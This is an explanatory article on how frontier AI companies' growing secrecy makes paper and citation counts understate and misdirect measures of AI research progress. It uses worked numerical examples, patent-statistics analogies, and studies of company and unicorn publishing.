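# Unpublished frontier lab research and the limits of paper counts as a measure of AI progress

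## Paper counts and why frontier AI companies stopped publishing freely

A bibliometric measure is a statistic built from publication records, such as the number of papers, citations or authors in a field. Governments, universities and journalists use such measures to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing and who is ahead. They can do so because scientists usually publish what they find, and through the 2010s the large technology companies mostly did the same in AI. The companies that now train the most capable models withhold the design of those models, the details of their training and many of the results behind them. A count of papers therefore leaves out research that probably matters a good deal to progress. It is hard to establish how much is missing, and whether including it would change only the totals or also the trends and rankings that people draw from them.

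### Where the counts come from

Most paper counts start from one of a few collections. arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. Conference proceedings matter more in AI than in most sciences because researchers present much of their best work at meetings such as NeurIPS and ICML. Scopus, a subscription database run by the publisher Elsevier, indexes journals and proceedings that meet its selection criteria. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of papers, authors and institutions that covers repositories as well as journals and conferences. The choice of collection affects the count, since a paper posted only on arXiv can be included in an OpenAlex count but not in a count of conference proceedings.

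The best-known analysis of these records is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes English-language records from OpenAlex and uses a program to match papers, by title and abstract, to a list of 15,000 computer-science topics. It counts about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer-science publications in the database. About 124,000 of the 2024 publications appeared in journals, and about 62,000 each in repositories and at conferences. The report also divides the total by country, sector and topic, and separately lists the 100 most-cited papers of each year.

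One of the chapter's main findings is that China leads in AI research while the United States leads in making notable models. China accounted for 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States for 7.3%, yet American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30. (The web edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35.) Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, judges which are notable based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. The claim that China leads in research rests on published papers, citations and patents. Stanford HAI concedes that volume doesn't measure quality and that bibliographic databases don't hold all research. The records also give no country for 39.3% of the 2024 papers, more than the Chinese and American shares combined.

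Universities produced 68.1% of the 2024 papers whose affiliation is known, and companies produced 11.5%. But companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Industry accounted for 17 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024.

Some of that fall may reflect companies withdrawing from open science, but part of it could be a change in whom company researchers write with. The same chapter credits Google with seven of the 100 papers for 2024 and Microsoft with five. Those counts are consistent with an industry total of six only if papers that companies wrote jointly with others are in another category. Citations also take years to accumulate, so the 2024 list may change.

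### Compute, method and weights

Frontier developers are companies, such as ChatGPT maker OpenAI, that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They can improve their models by using more computation or by using it better.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less training compute. If cleaner data let a second model match the first with 2 × 10²² operations, the gain would be threefold.

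OLMo 3.1 Think 32B is a real but loose example. Stanford HAI says it matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful pruning and curation of its data. Parameters are only one factor in compute, so the saving in operations may be quite different. "Matches" also overstates the result on at least one test. In the chapter's chart, OLMo 3 scores 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while every other model shown scores above 91%.

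Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute even when its developer doesn't disclose it. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the hardware and how the developer used it, or on the model's architecture and training data. When it has neither kind of information, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. A developer's methods are harder to work out. Outsiders may be able to tell that a model is unusually efficient without learning why. Developers used to share that kind of knowledge in papers.

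Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026. Having the weights lets other people run and adapt the model, but it does not give them the data or code used to produce it. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for four.

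### Why companies published

Technology companies are usually secretive, but until the early 2020s AI was an exception. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, attributes this mainly to hiring. The people who understood neural networks were academics, and for about a decade companies recruited them from universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Scientists who accepted kept a public record of their work and their standing among peers.

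In a 2016 email that OpenAI later released, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it came closer to building AI (Fortune, 2024). He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes" (VentureBeat). Elon Musk, a fellow founder who was then backing the company, agreed.

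Publishing also brought companies prestige. When a company publishes a method, academics and rivals test and extend it, and the company can read what they find. Google had shared core technology before the deep-learning boom. In 2004, two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, described MapReduce, the system that let the company spread a computation across thousands of unreliable machines. An article in the London Review of Books (2025) describes it as astonishing that Google published something so central to its business.

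The Transformer is the example that people in the field usually give. In 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a new design for neural networks that process language. Earlier designs mostly worked through a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer processes the whole passage together and computes, for each word, how much weight to give to every other word, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Anyone could build on the design, and OpenAI used it for GPT, whose T stands for "transformer". According to Albergotti, the paper's wide circulation greatly sped up the development of large language models. Google benefited because it could use whatever others learned about the design, but so did OpenAI, which would become its most dangerous competitor.

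### What changed after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Fortune, 2026). If a technique made a language model better or cheaper, a rival could now use it in a paid product within months.

By February 2024 Albergotti had found that leading firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company about publishing, the executive looked at him as if he had lost his mind, though this is an anecdote about one unnamed firm. Daniel Zhang, who managed policy work at Stanford HAI, told him that the big companies were still publishing plenty of research but that it was less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. If he was right, a company's paper count could hold steady while its papers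 became much less informative about the frontier. Anthropic, a frontier developer, described a policy with that effect. It said it remained committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, explains the change by comparing AI with pharmaceuticals. His comments appeared in a mid-2026 *Science* article that Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces at length. A drug company can publish a discovery and still own it because a patent protects the molecule, but AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cites the Transformer as a cautionary example. Google patented parts of it, but he doubts that anyone pays for them.

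The companies also have a safety argument, which predates ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The reasoning is that a published method is available to everyone, including people who would misuse it, and can't be withdrawn. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, worries about attackers who download a model and disable its safety features. His point applies most directly to weights, because someone who reads a paper about training methods still needs chips and data to use them, though a sufficiently rich competitor or government has both. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told *Science* that she fears the race towards more powerful general systems whether companies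 publish their research or keep it secret.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding research for competitive or safety reasons, because a method that makes a powerful model cheaper to train is both commercially valuable and potentially dangerous. OpenAI cited both reasons when it left the architecture out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023. Still, the more specific evidence points to competition. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withholding capabilities work, and the accounts of internal review at Google and Meta concern products and rivals.

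### Internal review at Google DeepMind and Meta

The most detailed account of a change in publication rules concerns Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, repeats this report and adds that researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing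 to the wider research community.

A six-month embargo delays a paper, at worst into the next year's total, but a review can remove it for good, either by refusing permission or by being so tiresome that authors give up. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web gives a number for either outcome, so the effect on DeepMind's output remains unmeasured. The reported concern with product weaknesses could also bias what gets published. If reviewers block unflattering results more often than flattering ones, the papers that appear will make the models look better than they are.

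Withdrawing the promise of publication is likely to drive away some of the researchers it attracted, and there are signs of trouble at DeepMind. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for every one in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

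The publication rules look like a minor cause of the departures, given where people went. Of the people who quit DeepMind in the preceding twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which offers much freedom to publish capabilities research. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies that had yet to go public. Some did complain that they had joined a research laboratory and ended up building products. But if researchers will now move to a more secretive employer for equity and frontier work, the old argument that openness helps recruit them is much weaker.

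Meta was slower to change. In February 2024 Albergotti called it the lone outlier, a company that made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. By the autumn of 2025 The Information was reporting that Meta had added an additional review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, and wanted the group to spend more time on products and less on sharing work that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, was upset enough to talk to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. heise online's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had kept researchers from publishing. Both the report and the denial could be true, since a company can add a review without forbidding publication.

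### Chinese developers

Several leading Chinese companies have taken the opposite approach. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on the public platform Hugging Face, and *Science*, as excerpted by Roughly Daily, counted it among the strongest open models to date. DeepSeek also releases weights, and both companies have issued long technical reports on how they built their models. Their reasons are less clear, but the incentives that once led American firms to publish may well apply, since a challenger needs to build a reputation and has less of a lead to give away.

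Chinese developers' openness complicates comparisons between countries. A study of privately held AI companies worth more than $1 billion, reported in *Science*, found that firms based in China consistently published more papers than their American counterparts. In Stanford HAI's wider data, companies account for about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones. Applied to each country's total, those shares come to roughly 4,600 company papers from the United States in 2024 and 8,200 from China. The estimate is crude because a paper with authors in both countries counts once for each, and many records lack a country. It also covers every kind of company, and few of them train frontier models. Some of China's lead in company papers may reflect a greater willingness to publish. But releasing a model's weights adds nothing to a paper count unless a paper comes with them, so these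 figures can miss some of what Chinese developers share.

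## How unpublished research distorts a paper count

The number of papers an organisation publishes depends on how much it discovers and how much of that it makes public. People who count papers to track AI progress usually care about the discoveries. But a company's count falls when it becomes less willing to publish, just as it would if it did less research.

### The coverage formula

Publication propensity is the share of its research results that an organisation publishes. Suppose AI research divides into sectors, such as universities and frontier developers. If sector i produces Nᵢ results in a year and its publication propensity is pᵢ, the number of papers, C, is

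C = Σ pᵢ × Nᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the sectors. Dividing C by the total number of results gives the count's coverage, which is the share of all results in the field that it captures.

The formula treats each published result as one paper, although researchers sometimes spread a finding over several. It also needs a rule for papers with authors in more than one sector. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which ranks countries, uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its contributors. The ranking includes only papers explicitly classified as AI or machine learning, so it misses some published work, and these omissions lower coverage just as unwritten papers do.

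Within a single sector, the growth rate of the count is the growth rate of N plus the growth rate of p. (The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates and close enough for small yearly percentages.) If a company produces 10% more results but publishes a 10% smaller share of them, its count falls by 1%. For the field as a whole, the growth rate of the count is the growth rate of true output plus the growth rate of coverage. Coverage can fall because organisations publish a smaller share of their results or, even if none of them changes its policy, because the ones that publish little are growing fastest.

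Small changes in coverage add up over time. In their study of long-run progress in AI, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) estimate that the production of patents and publications doubles every ten years, or grows by about 7% a year. If coverage fell by 2% a year, the underlying research would double in less than eight years. Secrecy has probably had little effect on their estimate, though, because it covers a long period and frontier companies began to retreat from publishing only recently.

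### The same problem in patent statistics

Economists have argued about a similar problem for decades, because companies patent some inventions and keep others secret. They call the share that a company patents its propensity to patent. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, surveyed the attempts to use patents as a measure of invention. In his simplest model, research adds an amount K to economically valuable knowledge. Nobody can observe K directly, but people can count patents, P:

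P = aK + v

Here a is the number of patents per unit of new knowledge and v is random error. Patents track knowledge well if a stays constant and the patented inventions are a random selection of all inventions. For papers, frontier AI companies probably violate both conditions, since they publish less than they used to and choose what to withhold.

People have often read a slowdown in patents as a slowdown in invention. In 1935 the sociologist Robert Merton noted that American patents had scarcely kept pace with population since 1885, and suspected that technical advance was slackening. After the Second World War, patent applications by Americans stayed roughly flat while research spending rose. Griliches estimated that between 1954 and 1987 applications fell by 1% to 2% a year relative to what spending and other factors would predict. Inventors might have been patenting a smaller share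 of their inventions, or research might have been yielding less. Griliches could not tell which from the data, but he favoured the first explanation. The number of patents granted also dropped sharply in 1979, but that was because the Patent Office had no budget to print the ones it had approved.

Differences in research spending typically accounted for about 90% of the variation in patents between firms, but only about 30% of the variation within a firm from year to year. Patent counts were therefore much more useful for comparing companies than for tracking one company over time. AI paper counts may not be useful even for comparing companies, because some companies publish detailed accounts of their models while their competitors publish very little.

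de Rassenfosse (2010), in *Productivity and Propensity*, writes the number of patents as the product of research effort, inventions per unit of effort and the share of inventions patented. Infinitely many combinations of productivity and propensity fit the same number of patents per unit of effort. An AI company with 40 papers might likewise have published 80% of 50 results or 10% of 400.

He proposes comparing productivity by the number of high-value patents per unit of research. The method assumes that the mix of valuable and worthless inventions is the same everywhere, and that companies patent inventions above a certain value at similar rates. He applied it to six industries in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and often found that an industry with fewer patents per unit of research than its foreign counterpart was more productive. In AI, the assumption that valuable inventions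 are disclosed at similar rates looks wrong. A university group that found a much cheaper way to train language models would almost certainly publish it, while a frontier company might well not. Counting only the best papers would therefore leave out the results that matter most to the comparison.

How much companies publish can also change quickly when their incentives do. *Keeping Invention Confidential* examines American companies that extract oil and gas by hydraulic fracturing. Some states require these companies to disclose the ingredients of their fracturing fluids unless they can support a claim that an ingredient is a trade secret. After a 2016 federal law strengthened trade secret protection, companies claimed substantially more trade secrets, and the ingredients they kept secret became more novel. The researchers could measure this because each claim left a record with regulators,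 whereas AI companies file no comparable list of the results they withhold.

Counts still have some value. De Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe (2009), in *A policy insight into the R&D-patent relationship*, found that differences between countries in patents per researcher reflected research productivity as well as the propensity to patent. But the limitations of patent statistics were still a core issue three decades after Griliches's survey, according to Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021) in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*.

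### A worked example

In this invented example, a field has an open sector, which publishes all its research, and a frontier sector, which becomes secretive. Over three years, the open sector doubles its research output and the frontier sector quadruples its own, but the share of research that the frontier sector publishes falls from 80% to 10%.

| | Year 0 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open results | 900 | 1,800 |
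| Open papers | 900 | 1,800 |
| Frontier results | 100 | 400 |
| Frontier papers | 80 | 40 |
| All results | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| All papers | 980 | 1,840 |
| Frontier share of results | 10% | 18.2% |
| Frontier share of papers | 8.2% | 2.2% |

The number of papers grows by 88% while true output grows by 120%. Coverage falls from 98% to 84%, which many users of such statistics would tolerate. The error is much worse for the frontier sector. That sector produces four times as many results, but the fraction it publishes falls to an eighth of its former level, so its number of papers halves. Someone who read only the papers would conclude that the sector had become a marginal part of the field, when its true share had nearly doubled.

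The paper count would have understated growth even if the frontier sector had published a constant share of its results. At a constant 10%, the count would have risen from 910 to 1,840, or by 102%. This figure is too low because the frontier sector is growing faster than the open one, and the count misses most of that growth.

### How much a withheld result matters

So far the example has treated every result as equally important. If each frontier result is instead worth ten open ones, the total value of the field's research rises from 1,900 to 5,800 units, or 3.05-fold. The value of the published part rises from 1,700 to 2,200, or only 1.29-fold. Coverage measured by value falls from 89% to 38%.

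Ten is an arbitrary choice, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

| Value of one frontier result, in open results | True growth | Growth of published value | Coverage in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.02-fold | 1.99-fold | 98% |
| 1 | 2.20-fold | 1.88-fold | 84% |
| 10 | 3.05-fold | 1.29-fold | 38% |
| 100 | 3.83-fold | 0.65-fold | 14% |

Every row has the same number of papers, 980 in year 0 and 1,840 in year 3. If frontier results are worth little, the count is nearly right. If they are worth a hundred times as much as the others, the published value of research falls by a third while the true value almost quadruples. The size of the error therefore depends mainly on how much the withheld results matter, and nobody can learn that from the count.

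Research on other inventions suggests that a few results may hold most of the value. De Rassenfosse cites a study of eight sets of inventions from companies and universities in which the most valuable tenth accounted for 48% to 93% of the returns. If AI research were similarly lopsided, a company that withheld the best tenth of its results and published the rest would reveal only 7% to 52% of the value.

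Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little Patents and Big Secrets*, offer a theoretical reason to expect companies to keep back their best results. In their model, disclosing an invention helps rivals imitate it and gives them some idea of how large an advance the inventor has made. When legal protection is weak, rivals don't copy small inventions, and inventors protect large ones mainly through secrecy. Legal protection seems weak for AI methods, given the doubts about whether anyone pays Google for its Transformer patents. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) restates the model's conclusion but argues that it is incomplete.

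Griliches reached almost the opposite conclusion about falling patent numbers. If patenting becomes more expensive and inventors have some idea of what their inventions are worth, they will stop patenting the least valuable ones. The number of patents could then fall a good deal with little loss of total value. The two arguments differ because a patent fee is much the same for a trivial invention as for an important one, whereas publishing a training method hurts a company more when the method is more useful to rivals. Anton and Yao's reasoning is therefore the better guide to frontier AI companies.

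Still, companies don't always know which results are important. Google, for example, published the Transformer. Much of the unpublished work at any lab is also failed experiments and routine engineering that nobody would have bothered to write up. The average withheld result could therefore be worth less than the average published one, even if the few most valuable advances are all secret.

### Understatement and misdirection

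A paper count can be too low without being misleading. If every sector always published half its results, the count would understate the total by half, but its growth rate and each sector's share would be correct. Misdirection is an error about the trend, or about which topic, country or institution is ahead. It occurs when the fraction of results published changes over time or differs between the groups being compared.

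The two errors can differ greatly in size. In year 3 of the unweighted example, the total is 16% too low, but the frontier sector's true share is more than eight times its apparent share. Scaling the count up by about 20% would correct the total, but correcting the share requires knowing which sector the missing results came from.

One can calculate how much secrecy it would take to reverse a ranking of countries by paper count. On the rough figures derived earlier from Stanford HAI's data, Chinese companies published about 8,200 AI papers in 2024 and American companies about 4,600. If the share of their results that American companies published was less than 56% of the Chinese companies' share, the American companies produced more results. That seems quite possible, especially among companies that train large models.

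Unpublished research is less likely to explain China's lead across all sectors, which was about 27,000 papers. For unpublished American company research to close that gap, the companies would have to publish only about 15% of their results while Chinese organisations published everything. Few of the companies in the data are frontier developers, so secrecy on that scale is unlikely. China therefore probably does lead in the number of results, although a large share of the papers have no recorded country. Whether it leads in the value of results depends on the unknown weights.

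Selective publication, such as Anthropic's policy of releasing safety research but not capabilities findings, can also distort which topics labs appear to study. If all 40 frontier papers in year 3 of the example were about safety, frontier labs would appear to have stopped capabilities research, regardless of what the 360 unpublished results were about.

Measures of institutional influence can move in opposite directions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 papers, found that research funded by large technology companies had a declining presence at top AI conferences but a growing influence on citations. Judged by paper counts alone, the companies would appear to be losing importance. Secrecy may have contributed to the decline, but other research also grew faster, which would lower the companies' share even if they published everything.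 The study also tracks who funded the papers rather than who wrote them, so it doesn't measure how much of their own laboratories' research the companies withhold.

### Why citation weights do not help

A simple paper count treats all papers as equal, and the usual remedy is to give more weight to papers that other researchers cite. This can work well for inventions that have been made public. In a study of CT scanners that Griliches describes, patents weighted by citations tracked the benefit to users more closely than a simple count of patents did. The simple count better tracked the manufacturers' research spending.

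Weighting results by citations gives unpublished ones no weight, because they have no citations. Weighting the published papers more accurately can also move measured growth further from true growth. Suppose citations measured importance perfectly, and each frontier paper in the example therefore counted ten times as much as an open one. Measured growth would fall from 1.88-fold to 1.29-fold, because the extra weight would go to published frontier papers, whose number had halved. True growth, measured by importance, was 3.05-fold.

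Secrecy also lowers the citation counts of published papers, because the references in a withheld paper are not counted. An academic method that every frontier developer uses may therefore receive fewer citations than a less useful one that is popular in universities. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis* warns that citation counts also reflect a field's size, its citation habits and its visibility. If an academic later rediscovers a secret method and publishes it, the academic will receive the citations, and the advance will appear to date from the rediscovery.

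Counting only high-quality work doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. For patents, a common test of quality is whether the owner filed in Europe, Japan and the United States. De Rassenfosse reports that a rise in these "triadic" patents looked like a burst of innovation but came from inventors becoming more likely to file in all three places. Counts of papers at top conferences carry the same risk, because a company can change what share of its best work it submits.

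### What happens to research productivity

Paper counts also feed into estimates of whether research is becoming harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the rate of progress as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Research productivity is therefore

research productivity = rate of progress ÷ research effort

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Keeping chip density doubling at about the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes, on average, less than an eighteenth as much to it.

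The OECD explains that critics question whether Bloom and colleagues' metric shows that ideas are getting harder to find. The metric measures progress in percentages, so a team that added the same number of bushels to crop yields every year would appear to become less productive as yields rose. However progress is defined, missing research effort is still a problem, because the metric divides progress by effort.

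If AI advances at the same rate in years 0 and 3 of the worked example, and each result takes one unit of effort, productivity falls by 55%, because effort rises from 1,000 to 2,200. Someone who measured effort by counting papers would see it rise only from 980 to 1,840 and would put the fall at 47%, because the count misses unpublished work. If each frontier result took ten times as much effort as an open one, productivity would fall by 67%, but the estimate from papers would still be 47%.

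Counting authors instead of papers leads to a similar error. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assembled data from arXiv on 115,235 machine-learning papers from 1993 to 2021 and their 223,703 authors. It calls this collection "the entire universe of machine learning papers" for those years. That was a more reasonable approximation when the leading companies still published freely. A researcher who now joins a frontier company and stops publishing disappears from such a dataset, although they may be working harder and with far more computing power.

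The error carries over to estimates of the returns to research, written r, which economists use to describe how strongly progress responds to effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out several ways to estimate r, the simplest of which is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs:

r = g_A ÷ g_I

For AI software, A could be how efficiently models use computation, which outsiders can try to estimate from released models, and I could be research effort. In the worked example, papers grow at a continuously compounded rate of 21% a year and true effort at 26%. Using papers for I would make r about 25% too high, however fast A grows. If each frontier result took ten times the effort, r would be about 77% too high. The more sophisticated statistical methods in *Estimating Idea Production* don't remove this error, because they assume that the inputs are measured correctly.

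The error goes the other way when a study treats papers as the output of research and divides them by the number of researchers or the money spent. Suppose that each unit of effort in the example yields one result in both year 0 and year 3, so researchers' productivity doesn't change. Papers per unit of effort would still fall from 0.98 to 0.84, a decline of 15%, and a reader might take this as evidence of diminishing returns. For the frontier sector alone, the figure would fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

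## What publication records show about AI companies

The companies that train the most capable models publish few papers, and their records in the standard databases are often incomplete. But companies as a whole have published more AI papers every year since 2021, with output growing at roughly the same rate as the field's. Studies of company publishing reach quite different conclusions depending on which firms they include and what they count as a paper.

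### The unicorn study

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, on how much AI unicorns (privately held AI companies worth more than $1 billion) contribute to the scientific literature. They listed the 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for papers whose first or last author worked at one of them, which they took as a sign of a substantial contribution. According to Grasso (2026) in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, they found 2,077 such papers, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints.

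More than half of the companies (166, or 52.4%) had no such paper. Output was very uneven among the others, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The 16 most prolific companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. They averaged about 78 papers each, while the other 135 companies that published anything averaged about six. OpenAI alone received 39.4% of all citations, the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii 26.6%, and Hugging Face 6.9%. Only 24 companies had ever led a paper with more than 200 citations.

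Only eight OpenAI researchers had five or more papers. The company has about 4,500 employees, but many of them don't do research, so the comparison is a little unfair. The study also appears to have listed only first and last authors. It identified 1,988 company authors for 2,077 papers, which would be very few if it had listed everyone, because AI papers usually have several authors and sometimes dozens. Someone who spent years as one of many contributors to large projects might not appear at all.

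The team also compared each company's valuation with its number of papers and found a correlation of 0.017, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 317 companies, chance alone could easily produce a correlation several times as large. The researchers conclude that investors almost entirely ignore a company's academic record. The result also counts against judging private AI companies by their papers, although valuation is a poor measure of technical achievement. Many unicorns sell products built on other companies' models and have little research to publish. The correlation does not distinguish them from companies that withhold important results.

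### Did unicorns lead 950 papers in 2025, or only take part in them?

According to press accounts, the unicorns were involved in 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, or about 0.1%, but the accounts differ on the companies' role. Herald Business reports that they had "a leading role" in all 950. The newspaper's Korean version, by 장 (2026), *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편*, uses a verb that means only that they were involved, and Grasso writes that they contributed.

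What the study implies about trends depends on whether company researchers led all 950 papers from 2025 or only took part in them. If they led them all, 2025 accounts for 46% of the 2,077 papers the unicorns led in 28 years, and they are publishing much more than they used to. If they only took part, the 950 can't be compared with the 2,077, and the figures don't show whether publishing has increased. They probably only took part, since a surge on that scale would be odd in a paper entitled *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, although the number of unicorns has also grown.

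The 0.1% share also depends on a broad definition of an AI paper. The total of 919,486 is more than three times Stanford's count of 258,000 for the year before. Even if all 950 papers met Stanford's narrower definition, the unicorns' share would be only about 0.4%.

### What silence means

The study covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded. This is a large omission, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and found that Google DeepMind received 58% of the citations (69,453 of 119,845). The unicorn study also counts only peer-reviewed papers and preprints, which excludes research that a company describes only on its own website. It acknowledges that it couldn't capture work that stayed inside a company or appeared under an undisclosed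 affiliation.

Ioannidis sees the lack of papers as a warning. He was an early critic of Theranos, the blood-testing company that reached a $9 billion valuation without a peer-reviewed paper to support its technology and turned out to be a fraud. He called its unpublished work "stealth research". His team argues that papers let others repeat a method, test a claim and see its limits, and that without them useless or harmful tools could spread, particularly in medicine. The team accepts that companies may have legitimate reasons to protect their technology and that people can reasonably disagree about whether companies have a duty to publish.

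Several researchers told *Science* that the pattern reflects business incentives. Nur Ahmed's comparison with drug companies and Mohamed Abdalla's doubts about Google's Transformer patents are part of this debate. Grasso says peer review can take months, which is too slow for many startups. People at Hugging Face talk of the "blogification" of research, in which companies announce models in posts and technical reports and release code or data outside academic channels. On this view, whether a company writes a paper matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for outsiders to check its claims.

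These replies explain why companies don't publish, but they don't fully answer Ioannidis, who asks how anyone can know that a claim is true. The comparison with Theranos is weakest for companies whose models the public can use. Outsiders can test a chatbot on new questions without its developer's permission, whereas Theranos's customers had no easy way to check its machines. But testing doesn't reveal how the developer built the chatbot, and a company that sells a medical AI system only to hospitals may be nearly as hard to check as Theranos was.

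### Papers, citations and adopted innovations

A small paper count did not always mean secrecy, even when companies published more freely. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, collected 66,175 papers that 23 leading companies published between 2010 and June 2023. They counted citations in the year of publication and the three years after it, so that older papers didn't have too great an advantage. Six of the companies show how far the number of papers could diverge from their influence:

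| Company | Papers | Mean citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

OpenAI had the fewest papers of all 23 companies, and Microsoft had 89 times as many. Yet OpenAI had carried out the largest known training run, for GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its paper count was low partly because of secrecy, but also because the company was small, with an average of only 31 of its researchers appearing as authors each year. Even if OpenAI had never withheld a result, it would have come last in a 2023 ranking by number of papers.

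Cottier and colleagues also tried to measure what companies contributed to the models of the day. They took a list of innovations from a survey of large language models, traced each one to the paper that first introduced it, and checked which innovations the ten largest publicly documented language models used. Google's innovations, including the Transformer, were the most widely adopted. OpenAI's were adopted about one-third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

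This method comes closer than a count of papers to measuring what people want to know, because it excludes work that nobody used. But an innovation must have a paper before anyone can trace it, and a model's developer must disclose its methods before anyone can tell whether the model uses the innovation. A technique that OpenAI invented and kept for its own models would not be counted. As developers disclose less, the method will increasingly measure influence among the models that still have detailed documentation.

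### Published papers that databases miss

OpenAlex, the catalogue behind many of these counts, has been particularly unreliable at linking papers to frontier developers. Cottier and colleagues found 81 papers that it linked to OpenAI, but 236 when they searched for the company's name in the affiliations written on the papers. They then compared the database with OpenAI's research page and restored 82 papers by hand, which raised the company's citation count from about 13,000 to 20,000. The original records for the GPT-3 paper, one of the company's best-known publications, didn't list OpenAI.

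OpenAlex also credited companies with work that wasn't theirs. It attributed to OpenAI a 2017 reprint of the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. One of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had since joined OpenAI, but none of the authors worked for a company when the paper first came out. The reprint's 18,199 citations would have badly distorted OpenAI's record, so the team removed it.

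Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, because the catalogue omits research that appears only on company websites. They had to collect Anthropic's work from its own site. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have shown no publications from one of the main frontier developers.

Databases can also create false trends. Microsoft Academic Graph, one of OpenAlex's sources, stopped adding new entries in 2021, and Cottier and colleagues noticed that OpenAlex held fewer papers for that year and especially for 2022. In this data, companies would appear to have published less in those years, at least partly because the records were incomplete.

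### Has company publishing fallen?

More recent records show no general fall. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. They took authors' affiliations from OpenAlex or the papers themselves and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. The model could also use email addresses where the affiliations were unclear. It classified 93 of 100 test papers correctly.

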